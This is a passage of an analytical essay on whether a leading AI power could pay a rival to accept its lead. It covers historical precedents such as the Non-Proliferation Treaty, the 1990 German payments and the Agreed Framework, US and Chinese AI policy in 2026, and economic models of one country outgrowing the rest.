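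Their model would not predict everything about the treaty, however. The model's leader stops sharing after its decisive breakthrough, but the nuclear powers already had the bomb when they signed and have kept sharing for more than half a century. The nuclear powers still had something to lose if other countries armed themselves. An AI leader might likewise keep paying after its breakthrough if other countries could still build something dangerous to it.

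#### Did the help spread the bomb?

Stafford and Trager cite three statistical studies suggesting that nuclear assistance made the states that received it more likely to pursue nuclear weapons, acquire them, or both. Matthew Kroenig (2009) studied the most sensitive transfers, such as the means to enrich uranium. Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) studied ordinary agreements on civilian cooperation, and Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) studied technical aid from the IAEA. Trager's *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) notes that critics of the treaty think its promise of peaceful technology led some states to develop weapons they would not otherwise have built.

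The correlation could also arise because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for a reactor. Some of the states that received help might therefore have started weapons programmes anyway. Statistical controls for a country's wealth or its enemies remove only part of this problem, because nobody can measure a government's intentions directly.

Fuhrmann also found that states which had joined the treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. Rebecca Davis Gibbons (2020) found that the prospect of civilian technology persuaded some states to join. After India's test, most of the main suppliers began to help only states that belonged to non-proliferation agreements. So civilian help can make a bomb easier to build, but it can also persuade a government to promise not to build one. Which effect is larger probably depends on how sensitive the technology is and how closely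 inspectors watch it. Stafford and Trager name Egypt and Ukraine as countries that civilian help seems to have persuaded, although alliances and security guarantees also kept many states from arming.

Dane Swango (2014) doubts that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was a bargain in which states gave up the bomb in return for help with nuclear technology. When the United States accepted the treaty, it had not committed itself to helping the states that renounced the bomb, and it was willing to share technology with some that did not sign. If a country could get the help without signing, the help was not given in exchange for signing. But Swango also reports that non-aligned states and the superpowers' own allies said they could not join such an unequal system without getting something in return. The promise of assistance seems to have helped get the treaty through, and to have become a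 real condition only after 1974.

The recipients were mostly allies and bystanders. The United States and the Soviet Union, each other's main rivals, jointly compensated third parties but did not limit their own arms race. The treaty is therefore a better precedent for a joint American and Chinese offer to the rest of the world than for an American offer to China.

### Paying for the Soviet withdrawal from Germany, 1990

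In 1990 the Soviet Union had more than 300,000 soldiers in East Germany. As one of the four powers that had occupied Germany in 1945, it also had a legal say in whether the country could unite. Helmut Kohl, the West German chancellor, wanted Moscow to give up that say, withdraw the soldiers, and accept a united Germany in NATO, the alliance formed to oppose the Soviet Union.

West Germany began by guaranteeing a bank loan of 5 billion marks that summer, when the Soviet Union was struggling to pay its foreign creditors. In July Mikhail Gorbachev agreed that a united Germany could stay in NATO. Kohl promised to limit its armed forces to 370,000 and to renounce nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. NATO would station no foreign troops or nuclear weapons in the former East Germany.

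They then argued about the price of the withdrawal. In September, days before the ministers were due to sign the final treaty, Gorbachev told Kohl by telephone that 8 billion marks was not enough. Kohl eventually offered 12 billion, plus an interest-free credit of 3 billion. Well over half of the 12 billion was for building homes for the returning soldiers. The rest would cover their upkeep until they left, their transport home and their retraining. With the earlier loan, the total came to about 20 billion marks, less than 1 per cent of West Germany's output that year.

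The ministers signed on 12 September, and Germany united three weeks later. The last Russian soldiers left at the end of August 1994, four months early. The Soviet Union had collapsed by then, but the payments and the withdrawal it had agreed to continued.

Historians disagree about how much the money mattered. The Soviet economy was failing, and Gorbachev had asked for credits more than once. But East Germany's voters had already chosen parties that wanted quick unification, and Gorbachev was unwilling to use force to stop them. His concession on NATO came after the 5 billion loan and before the argument over the 12 billion. This timing suggests the larger sum bought an orderly and fairly quick withdrawal, and unity had other causes.

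One part of the settlement later became a Russian grievance. In February 1990 the American secretary of state, James Baker, talked to Gorbachev about NATO not moving eastwards. Historians dispute whether he meant this as a promise about countries beyond Germany. The final treaty restricted forces only in the former East Germany, and NATO admitted Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999. Germany made the payments, which had a set amount and schedule, but the reassurance about NATO was oral and vague, and it did not bind anyone once Russia was weaker.

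### The Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994

In 1994 the United States believed North Korea was extracting plutonium for bombs from a reactor at Yongbyon, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site. Former President Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June and negotiated the outline of a freeze. The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October.

North Korea agreed to shut down the reactor and its plutonium plant, stop building two larger reactors, let IAEA inspectors monitor the frozen sites, and eventually dismantle them. In return, an international consortium would build it two light-water reactors, which are harder to use for making bombs, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, North Korea would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States also promised formal assurances that it would not use nuclear weapons against North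 Korea, and the two countries were to move towards normal relations. The reactors would cost about $4.6 billion, most of which South Korea and Japan agreed to pay.

The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years, but the rest of the agreement fell behind schedule. Republicans won control of Congress a few weeks after the signing, and many of them disliked paying for the oil, which often arrived late. The United States was slow to lift sanctions. Builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002, only months before the reactors were due.

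That October, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, which is the other route to a bomb. The consortium stopped its oil shipments. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and restarted the reactor. It tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

Critics of the agreement blame North Korea for taking the oil while working on a uranium bomb. Its defenders reply that the freeze had kept North Korea from producing enough plutonium for dozens of bombs, and that the Bush administration could have bargained over the uranium without giving up the freeze. They also point to the late deliveries. Both accounts can be true, because each government held something back in case the other cheated, which gave the other a reason to do the same. The United States, for instance,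 would not deliver the essential nuclear parts of the reactors until inspectors had resolved their doubts about North Korea's past, and North Korea was unlikely to give up the option of building a bomb in return for reactors that did not yet exist.

### What the successful deals had in common

The table compares the five cases on four conditions that might explain how they turned out.

| Case | Rival's alternative to a deal | When payment would come | Verification | Was the payer gaining power? | Outcome |
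|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Good: its own bomb within about three years | Last, after Soviet disclosure | Intrusive, and dangerous for the Soviet Union | No: its monopoly would not last | Refused |
| Marshall Plan | Fair: recovery without American credits | Over several years, if Congress approved | Joint review of each country's resources | Yes | Refused |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Poor for most states, good for a few | Continuously, for decades | Inspectors at civilian sites | Roughly steady | Widely accepted, with some defections |
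| German unification | Poor: an expensive army in a state that was dissolving | Some before the concessions, most during the withdrawal | Easy: anyone could see the troops leave | Yes, partly through the deal itself | Both sides carried it out |
| Agreed Framework | Risky, but it could make plutonium at once | Oil every year, reactors after nearly a decade | Good at known sites, none at hidden ones | Yes | Froze plutonium for eight years, then collapsed |

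A rival's prospects without a deal seem to have mattered a great deal. Stalin could expect his own bomb within a few years and refused to trade it for anything. Gorbachev had little to gain by keeping his army in Germany, so a modest sum was enough. But poor prospects do not guarantee a deal, since a desperate government may attack instead. Gorbachev was unwilling to attack, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal was still intact, so he could accept a much weaker position in Europe without fearing conquest. An AI leader that wanted a declining rival to accept its decline as calmly would have to leave it with similar protection against conquest.

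The German deal also paid out faster than the North Korean one. Germany paid while the soldiers were leaving, so each side could soon tell whether the other was keeping its word. North Korea stopped its reactor at once but waited eight years for a building site. The Baruch Plan would similarly have required the Soviet Union to make the first large concession and the United States the last. An AI leader could copy the German arrangement by paying for each step as the rival completed it, but only if the rival's concession can be divided into steps.

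Troops are much easier to detect than research. North Korea's uranium programme could run in a few undeclared buildings, and a small team improving an AI model would be even harder to find. Very large data centres, like garrisons, are easier to find, which is why Plan A's inspectors would concentrate on chips. But a government can still satisfy inspectors at every known site while working at an unknown one, as the United States accused North Korea of doing.

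The payer's growing power explains less than commitment theory would suggest. The Soviet Union accepted a deal in 1990 although it was growing weaker every month, and the promises with figures attached were kept, perhaps because Germany had nearly finished paying by the time the imbalance was greatest. Moscow failed to secure its long-term aim, a say in Europe's security.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

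None of these economies was growing at close to 20 per cent a year. Kohl could pay the whole price out of a few years' budgets, so Gorbachev did not have to rely on a promise about a Germany many times richer. In the two-period example, a rival that valued every unit of wealth equally needed about 40 per cent of an output that did not yet exist. None of these cases tests whether a state would believe a promise that large. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is the only one that has lasted for generations, and the help it provides is worth very little compared with the recipients' economies.

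Zaidi and Dafoe give other reasons for caution in comparing atomic energy with AI. Governments owned nuclear technology in its early decades, while companies develop most AI. Additional nuclear weapons add little to a state's security once it can reliably retaliate, but AI has no obvious point at which more of it stops being useful. A rival might therefore accept a minimum nuclear deterrent but find no minimum share of AI that felt safe. On the other hand, a deal was harder in 1946 because the great powers had incompatible economic systems and knew less about each other than today's do.

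They also warn that the Baruch Plan is a single observation, and that one large shock might have changed its outcome. They recommend studying how the people involved reasoned and what they misunderstood, and giving less weight to how it ended. Five cases are only a little better than one, and these are not a random sample, because they are famous for ending in a treaty or a crisis. The sample leaves out offers that governments considered but never made, and quiet payments that kept a dispute from becoming famous.

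Counting successes would also require a verdict on each case, and historians have not settled those verdicts. Someone who thinks North Korea would otherwise have had dozens of bombs by 2002 may call the Agreed Framework a success that ended too soon. Someone who agrees with Swango may not count the treaty as a purchase. With five cases, changing one verdict moves the success rate by 20 percentage points.

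## Would the leading country pay, and which countries would it pay?

When West Germany paid for the Soviet withdrawal, its voters could watch the soldiers leave. An American president who wanted to pay China would have to ask for far more money, and the public would see no change if the payments worked.

Suppose the leader's output is 100 a year and a war would cost it half of that for ten years, a total of 500 ignoring growth. Paying the rival 5 a year is then worthwhile if it lowers the yearly chance of war by more than one percentage point. No government could measure so small a change, so after twenty peaceful years the leader would have spent 100 and nobody could prove that the payments had prevented a war.

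The payments would also go to a country that most Americans have viewed unfavourably for years. At five per cent of output, they would be about twenty times what the United States spent on foreign aid in 2023, which was about 0.24 per cent of its national income. In 2025 the government closed the agency that handled most of that aid.

### Who holds the money, and who would have to agree

In the United States, as Friedman points out in his critique of Plan A, private companies own the laboratories and data centres, so the profits would go first to their shareholders rather than to the government. If those profits came to a fifth of the leader's output, the present 21 per cent federal tax on company profits would raise 4.2 per cent of output, which is less than the payment of 5 per cent. The government would also lose revenue from taxes on personal income and wages, which supply most of its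 money and would shrink if AI did most of the work.

American workers would probably have the first claim on any AI wealth the US government collected. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay on countries that don't build leading AI, Anton Leicht expects AI companies and moderate politicians to work hard to calm American voters, who could demand that the government tax the companies heavily, seize them or shut them down. Foreigners can't vote in American elections, and a president who had just promised an income to people who had lost their jobs would find it hard to justify sending some of the money to China.

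Congress would have to approve a cash payment, and a formal treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present. Companies could challenge the arrangement in court if it took their property. Friedman adds that a government can win an election and still lack the agencies and legal powers that such an arrangement would need. Even a treaty the Senate approved might not last. George W. Bush took the United States out of the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences without a Senate vote.

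Sharing access would take less legislation. The Commerce Department decides which advanced chips companies may sell abroad, so a president could allow more sales without asking Congress for money. The companies would lobby for this because they would profit. But a rival would have little reason to count on such a concession, because the next president could reverse it just as easily and Congress may not leave the decision to presidents for much longer. Senators have proposed letting Congress review licences to sell advanced AI chips to China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026).

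If China were the leader, its government could start or stop payments quickly, without having to win a vote. According to Friedman, Beijing has considerable capacity to finance infrastructure and direct companies, but much less capacity to accept limits on the Party that outsiders would believe.

### Ransom, autocrats and copycats

Americans have argued about payments to adversaries before. In January 2016 the United States flew $400 million in cash to Iran, the first part of a $1.7 billion settlement over weapons that Iran had paid for before its 1979 revolution and never received. The cash arrived as Iran was releasing American prisoners, and Republicans called it a ransom. The payment became an issue in that year's presidential campaign even though the Obama administration could argue that it was returning Iran's own money. A wealth share would be a gift, and it would be many times larger.

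One objection to paying is that the money would strengthen an autocratic government, which could spend it on police and surveillance. Defenders of an offer can reply that the Chinese Communist Party already governs a huge economy with its own AI industry, so a payment is unlikely to decide whether the party survives, whereas a war could kill many of the people it governs. This reply is persuasive for a modest payment but less so for a large one. If the American economy grew tenfold, 5 per cent of it would be worth most of what China produces today.

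Another objection is that payments would reward the ability to threaten. Suppose the rival receives 5 a year, and a third country could make itself equally dangerous by spending 3 a year. If it then received the same payment, it would gain 2 a year. The leader could pay that country slightly more than 2 a year to stay out of the race, but doing this for five such countries would add more than 10 a year to the original 5.

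In practice, few countries could get that far. Leicht thinks middle powers (rich countries without leading AI) could not catch up in an open market, because the leading companies can use their models, revenue and users to improve faster. A treaty could also fix the list of recipients in advance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear powers, so a latecomer gains no legal standing by testing one. A latecomer can still be offered benefits, as North Korea was in 1994.

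An offer would be easier to defend if it looked like trade. If a Chinese fund bought shares in American AI companies at the market price, as Bostrom's proposal would allow, taxpayers would not be giving China anything. The same is true of selling China chips or access to models. Opponents would then object on security grounds instead of calling the offer a ransom, and recent American policy suggests that they would often win.

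### What governments have done so far

By the start of December 2026, no government had publicly offered a rival a share of its AI wealth. The United States had restricted sales to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei since 2019, and sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since 2022. Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, reported that by the end of its 2026 financial year it could effectively no longer compete in China's data-centre market, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026).

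Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries' data centres, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to restrict this. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a 2022 model, can supply. The rule matters for any future offer because rented computing is one of the safer benefits for a leading country to share, and Washington was unwilling to share even that in large amounts.

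President Trump was less strict than some of his officials. In December 2025 he said that Nvidia could sell its H200, then one generation behind its best chips, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received a quarter of the revenue. The following November he suggested in a Fox News interview that China might get the newer Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But China would pay for this delayed access, and no report of the idea mentions a Chinese promise to hold back in return.

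Congress would have to approve a cash payment, and it was moving towards tighter chip controls. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, and senators wanted to make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American restrictions on Chinese chipmakers. An analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* expected Democrats to press for stricter controls when the new Congress met in January.

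Ryan Hass, a China specialist, argues in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* that the controls have not throttled Chinese progress and have sped up China's drive for self-reliance, which he concedes was always China's goal. He thinks the United States gave up future leverage, because it can no longer threaten to cut off what it has already cut off. Self-reliance also weakens an offer of access, because China will concede less to get American chips as its companies learn to do without them.

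#### Sales to partners

Washington was more generous to its partners, but it mostly offered to sell them AI. In November 2026 the Commerce Department chose 33 industry groups, from 78 applications, for an export programme that uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence". According to the Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*, the government helps the groups market complete packages of chips, models and applications to foreign buyers. The groups also get faster export licences and help finding federal finance, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, though their customers still pay for the packages. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not Too late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to use the programme as economic statecraft instead of approving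 deals that the industry would make anyway.

Partners also face restrictions. In the same month the United States and nine other countries, among them Britain, India, Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which NTV's *ABD ve 9 ülke arasında yeni yapay zeka anlaşması* (2026) describes. The new chip rule took effect later that week and placed further licence requirements on sales to two of the signatories. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), it required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and four other countries, with an exemption for American companies, and for those going to the Emirates, with an exemption for approved buyers.

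#### China's offers to developing countries

In July 2026 China and 28 other countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). He also offered cooperation centres for several regional organisations and a Chinese weather-forecasting system for thirty countries, according to aicentral's *China Plants The Flag*. No major Western democracy joined, but Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia did. Four months later, all three were on the American list for new chip licences.

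These offers are small. A thousand training places a year, spread across the developing world, would not change any country's prospects in a boom. China is also making them to countries outside the contest for AI leadership, to win influence and support for its ideas about governing AI. It has not proposed to share AI wealth with the United States, and has little apparent reason to while it is behind.

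#### What the two governments have discussed

Trump and Xi agreed at the White House in September 2026 to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the dialogue was to cover both the risks and the benefits of AI, but the published plans are almost entirely about risks. In a speech on 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models and for keeping humans in charge of them. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

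The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's account promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

The year's events are weak evidence about what either government would do if it feared an attack. West Germany later offered Moscow billions of marks, but it was not doing so in 1988. The events do suggest that current policy is far from an offer of AI wealth, and that supporters of one would first have to persuade the people who wrote the current controls.

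### Friedman's objection

Friedman's main complaint about Plan A is that Washington would refuse the terms that would make the deal worth signing for Beijing, which are published research and time to catch up. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American advantage, Beijing would see it as "technologically enforced containment". Inspections can show whether each side is keeping the terms, but they cannot make the terms acceptable.

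This seems to contradict Fearon, who showed that some bargain is always better for both sides than war. Both can be right if the people who must approve the bargain misjudge what they would get without it. When a leader has a 70 per cent chance of winning, any split of Fearon's $100 that gives it between $50 and $90 is better for both sides than war. But suppose most senators believed the United States was certain to win and would lose only $5. They would value war at $95 and refuse anything less, while the rival would never concede more than $90. A government that expected to win the race easily could make the same mistake and demand too much, even if it never thought about war.

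The objection is strongest where the two countries want the same thing, such as the technological lead, and weaker where they want different things. Beijing might value a promise of non-interference, a secure nuclear deterrent and a steady supply of new medicines more than Washington would value withholding them. Friedman doubts, however, that the Party would give up its technological independence for any of them.

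He would start with smaller steps, including crisis hotlines, common tests for dangerous capabilities, managed access to each other's declared civilian computing, and conditional relief from export controls. Some of this already exists. The two countries pledged in 2024 to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and in 2026 they added the incident channel and the broader agreement on military decisions. These agreements required them to give up almost nothing. The steps that would require larger concessions are still missing, since no reported deal ties relief from export controls to restraint in AI.

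Friedman also notes that the Plan A group itself estimates about a 48 per cent chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Congress would be reluctant to commit money for decades if it knew this. He recommends domestic laws that could survive a change of leader, but passing them would require the broad support that a payment to China currently lacks.

### Who would get the money?

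If a leader pays for acquiescence, it will pay states that could otherwise cause trouble. In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader has little reason to pay a state too far behind to threaten it. On this logic, China might receive a share, and perhaps Russia because of its nuclear weapons, while Kenya and Portugal would receive nothing and would have to accept whatever the leader and its rival agreed.

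In his essay, Leicht expects that countries left out would not become destitute, since they would go on growing at roughly the pace of the past two centuries, but would lose their influence over the countries that pulled ahead. Suppose such a country has a tenth of the leader's output and grows by 3 per cent a year while the leader grows by 20 per cent. After twenty years its output will have risen by about 80 per cent but will be less than half a per cent of the leader's.

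He argues that Washington has already begun to favour American buyers. When Anthropic first released its Mythos model in April 2026, it gave access only to selected users, none of them companies or governments outside the United States, and the American government intervened when Anthropic wanted to extend access. An executive order later gave the government exclusive use of new frontier models for up to 30 days before their release. In a dispute with Anthropic over cybersecurity, the administration used its export-control powers to cut off global access to another model, Claude Fable 5. American allies lost access too, so friendly relations with the United States did not guarantee it.

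*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) focuses on the "Global Majority", roughly the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Wiaterek and Snoeij see AI benefit sharing becoming a contest for influence between the United States and China, much like foreign aid. They think it could concentrate power further, because few other countries could supply AI, so a recipient would have to choose between the two. Earlier promises to share have often disappointed poorer countries. Some, for example, supplied genetic material for medical research but usually received no share of the resulting products.

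They list four obstacles to fairer sharing:

- Governments treat AI as a matter of national security and so restrict its spread.
- Countries lack common rules on transparency and intellectual property.
- The private companies that lead the field see little profit in poorer markets.
- Many poorer countries lack the infrastructure and trained people to use what they are offered.

An offer to a rival would remove none of these, and the first might get worse if the leader and its rival agreed to keep dangerous technology to themselves.

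#### Why a leader might include weaker states

Some states without leading AI have something the leading country needs. Leicht names ASML's lithography machines, South Korean memory chips and Taiwanese chip factories, and thinks that German, Italian and Japanese manufacturing and Indian drug production could become similarly important. Friedman criticises Plan A for assuming that such countries would join easily, arguing that each would bargain over security guarantees, access and exemptions. These countries could probably get a share of the AI wealth by refusing to sell, without threatening anyone.

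Leicht also suggests that countries offer sites, electricity and money for American data centres in return for access to the models that run there. The United States would have a reason to honour the deal, since breaking it could mean losing computing power it had already paid for. This works like Patell and Guest's escrow, except that the host is the beneficiary. A poor country with an unreliable electricity supply would have much less to offer. These advantages may not last, because AI may find substitutes for the machines and factories that are scarce today.

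Wiaterek and Snoeij hope that a country with a large market might bargain on behalf of others, and they suggest India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market. India has since signed the American supply-chain declaration, but the reported terms cover protecting technology and attracting investment, and include nothing about better access for other countries.

Weaker states can also help to enforce a deal. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, serves Chinese customers from data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere in South-East Asia, and the American authorities suspect it of illegally diverting Nvidia chips to China. Any agreement that limited China's computing power would depend on inspections in such places. Washington has so far relied on licences, but a host government would have more reason to inspect its data centres closely if it also stood to lose a share of AI wealth.

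Competition between the leader and its rival also gives other countries some bargaining power. A government that could plausibly join either side may receive offers from both, as some did during the Cold War, while one with no realistic alternative may get nothing. This bargaining power would shrink if the leader and its rival reached an agreement, so a deal that made the world safer might also leave poorer countries with less.

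A much richer leading country could easily afford to be generous. Giving $1,000 a year to each of the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty would cost about $700 billion, or a little over 2 per cent of what the United States produces now. If its economy grew tenfold, the same payments would take about 0.23 per cent, almost exactly the share of national income it spent on foreign aid in 2023. The United States would not have to be threatened into paying this much if Americans stayed about as generous as they were that year.

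A fund that paid every person in the world an equal amount might even make it easier to pay the rival. China would receive about 17 per cent of the total, because it has about 17 per cent of the world's people. The payment would not reward a threat, and critics would find it harder to call it a ransom. But to give China 5 per cent of the leader's output, the fund would have to distribute about 29 per cent of that output, and voters are unlikely to agree to that. If China needed only 0.4 per cent, the figure in the two-period example for a rival that valued every doubling of wealth equally, a fund of about 2.4 per cent would be enough. Most of the rest would go to people whose governments could not have demanded it.

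## Would an accepted offer make an economic lead decisive?

Suppose the rival accepts the offer, the payments arrive, nobody attacks, and the leader's economy keeps growing faster than everyone else's. Could the leader come to dominate the world through growth alone?

Tom Davidson's August 2025 Forethought post considers whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world. He thinks that growth might give a country a decisive strategic advantage without any aggression towards others. But he sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop it, and a country that could see itself becoming irrelevant would have good reason to try. An accepted offer would close this gap in his argument, because once rivals had acquiesced, only economic forces could hold the leader back.

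### How one country could outgrow the others

Davidson uses an equation to show how AI could make larger economies grow faster:

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*<sub>0</sub> / (1 − *kY*<sub>0</sub>*t*)

where *Y*<sub>0</sub> is output at the start and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times output, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. Two countries with the same *k* follow the same curve, with the smaller one some years behind.

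Suppose one economy is 50 per cent larger than another, and both grow by 3 per cent a year. The larger one is then about 14 years ahead. If growth speeds up along the same path for both, it stays 14 years ahead, but the ratio between their outputs grows. Once output doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader is 128 times as large and produces more than 99 per cent of their combined output. The growth equation can't hold forever, since it implies infinite output at a finite date. Davidson's argument requires growth to speed up only until output doubles every couple of years, and he thinks that near the limits of technology it could double in weeks.

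Trade complicates this, because countries that trade freely grow together. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if it stopped trading with other countries, they could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share through its lead in AI. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the United States would produce about 72 per cent of world output. A similar rise would take China to two thirds. But the comparison is loose, because Britain started at about 1 per cent and took four centuries to reach less than a tenth.

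A bloc might not need such a rise. By Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together already produce about 50.5 per cent. But its members would have to consider that the bloc could later split. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the other 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology such as democracy might hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could prevent such a split at home. The weaker members might still want a guaranteed share like the one the leader offers its rival.

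### Whether the others could copy their way back

Davidson is least sure about the diffusion of technology between countries, which helped Japan and China to grow quickly in the twentieth century. A company that sells access to its AI lets foreign competitors train their own models on its answers. A government could hardly stop other countries from buying a few robots and taking them apart.

Ordinary commerce would spread the technology further. The leader would have plenty of AI, but most of the world's workers and factories would be elsewhere. An American AI might show German workers how to make better robots in existing German factories, and those robots would then build the next generation there. Davidson sees two situations in which a government might stop its companies from selling AI abroad. A small group might seize power and set out to dominate the world, or the United States and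 its allies might try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending the present controls on chips. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a large, well-coordinated effort to stop the technology from spreading. He is unsure whether the United States or its bloc would ever exceed 90 per cent of world output.

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group proposed Plan A, thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion. In a written exchange with Davidson, he argued that people leak secrets, spy and reverse-engineer products at human speed. If AI made the leader's progress 100 times faster than normal, a foreign team that needed a year to copy a machine would finish long after the machine was obsolete. Fewer secrets would leak, too, because AIs would do the research and few humans would know them. He thinks even a small country with a large enough head start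 could outgrow everyone else if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

Davidson answered that copying should speed up as much as inventing, because the other countries would have AI too. He granted that in a very fast scenario a six-month lead might be equivalent to having a thousand times more researchers, each thinking four times faster. But he expects this burst of software progress to run out, and the others to obtain nearly equal AI while everyone is still building factories. Kokotajlo expects the factories to be built so quickly that the leader would already own most of what mattered by the time the others caught up.

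Their disagreement affects the timing of an offer. If Kokotajlo is right, the rival has only months to accept or refuse, and by the time of any later promise it would have nothing left to bargain with. If Davidson is right, the leader must keep its technology at home for years while paying the rival, and some forms of payment would transfer that technology to the rival.

### Two routes to a lasting lead

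Sytsma examined the same question in the RAND study published in February 2026, using a model with one leader and one follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in their hardware. After any initial head start has faded, the gap in quality, Δ*x*, changes each year by

λΔ*x* + βΔ*z*

where Δ*z* is the gap in use. If λ is negative, the follower's copying tends to close the gap. If it is positive, better AI speeds up AI research by enough to widen it. The term β measures how much a country learns by using its AI.

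When λ is positive, the lead can reinforce itself, because wider use improves the leader's AI and better AI leads to wider use. Sytsma calls this route frontier-driven. In one of his illustrations, each of these effects has a strength of 0.9, while the gaps in AI quality and use would otherwise both shrink at a rate of 0.2 a year. The lead grows because 0.9 × 0.9 is greater than 0.2 × 0.2. A shortage of chips or electricity usually interrupts this loop, but the gap can still widen through a second route, which Sytsma calls accumulation-driven. On this route, a richer country spends its extra income on new capacity faster than a poorer one can, so the gap can widen even when copying is fast.

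Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random values for the uncertain quantities. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which means growing about 26 percentage points a year faster. This share ranged from 39 to 62 per cent, depending on how long the head start lasted and how quickly investment responded. The median time to reach the hundredfold gap was about 10 years by the frontier-driven route and 14.5 years by the accumulation-driven route. In about a fifth of the runs the lead faded. In the rest it was still growing, but the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

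The figure of one half depends heavily on the range he chose for λ. He drew it evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five runs out of eight. Going by his totals, nearly 80 per cent of the runs with a positive λ ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the rest. For anyone who doubts that AI research will feed on itself, the chance is therefore closer to one in twenty than one in two. The upper limit of the range assumes that a quarter of the leader's extra progress in software stays out of the follower's reach.

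The model also leaves out explicit trade and third countries, and it assumes that AI substitutes perfectly for human workers and never escapes control. It tracks incomes, and Sytsma stresses that he leaves open whether a much richer country could coerce others.

He let the follower respond once the leader was five times richer, by slowing the leader's research and restricting its supply of hardware. The strongest version of this response prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the accumulation-driven cases but only 12 per cent of the frontier-driven ones. Responding earlier helped more than responding more forcefully. So a rival that accepts an offer on trial, intending to reconsider once it sees how far behind it has fallen, may act too late. It would also have to work out early which route the leader was taking, since its remaining leverage would depend on that.

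### How much the leader could give away

Neither Davidson nor Sytsma includes a payment to the rival. A simple example shows how one would change the outcome.

Suppose the leader produces 60 units a year and the rival 40. Each country grows by 0.1 per cent a year for every unit of output it reinvests. Each reinvests everything except what the leader gives away. Without a gift, the leader grows by 6 per cent in the first year and the rival by 4. Now suppose the leader gives away a fraction *s* of its output.

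If the rival consumes the gift, its growth stays at 4 per cent. The leader still pulls away if 60(1 − *s*) is greater than 40, so *s* must be below one third. If the rival reinvests the gift, the leader pulls away only if 60(1 − *s*) is greater than 40 + 60*s*, so *s* must be below one sixth. If *s* were a quarter, the leader would grow at 4.5 per cent, faster than a rival that consumed the gift (4 per cent) but slower than one that built factories with it (5.5 per cent).

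Smaller gifts slow the leader down but don't stop it. If it gives away nothing, it has about 86 per cent of the two countries' combined output after fifteen years. If it gives away a tenth, it has about 76 per cent when the rival consumes the gift and about 70 per cent when the rival reinvests it.

The limits rise steeply with the size of the lead.

| Leader's share of combined output | Largest gift if the rival consumes it | Largest gift if the rival reinvests it |
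|---|---|---|
| 50.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 60% | 33% | 17% |
| 75% | 67% | 33% |
| 90% | 89% | 44% |

A bloc with barely more than half of world output, like Davidson's, could afford to pay almost nothing. If it gave the rest of the world 5 per cent of its output, the rest would outgrow it whether or not they consumed the money. A leader with 90 per cent could give away two fifths of its output and keep pulling ahead. The leader could therefore afford the largest payments when it had the least need to make them, so the rival would again depend on a promise of larger payments later.

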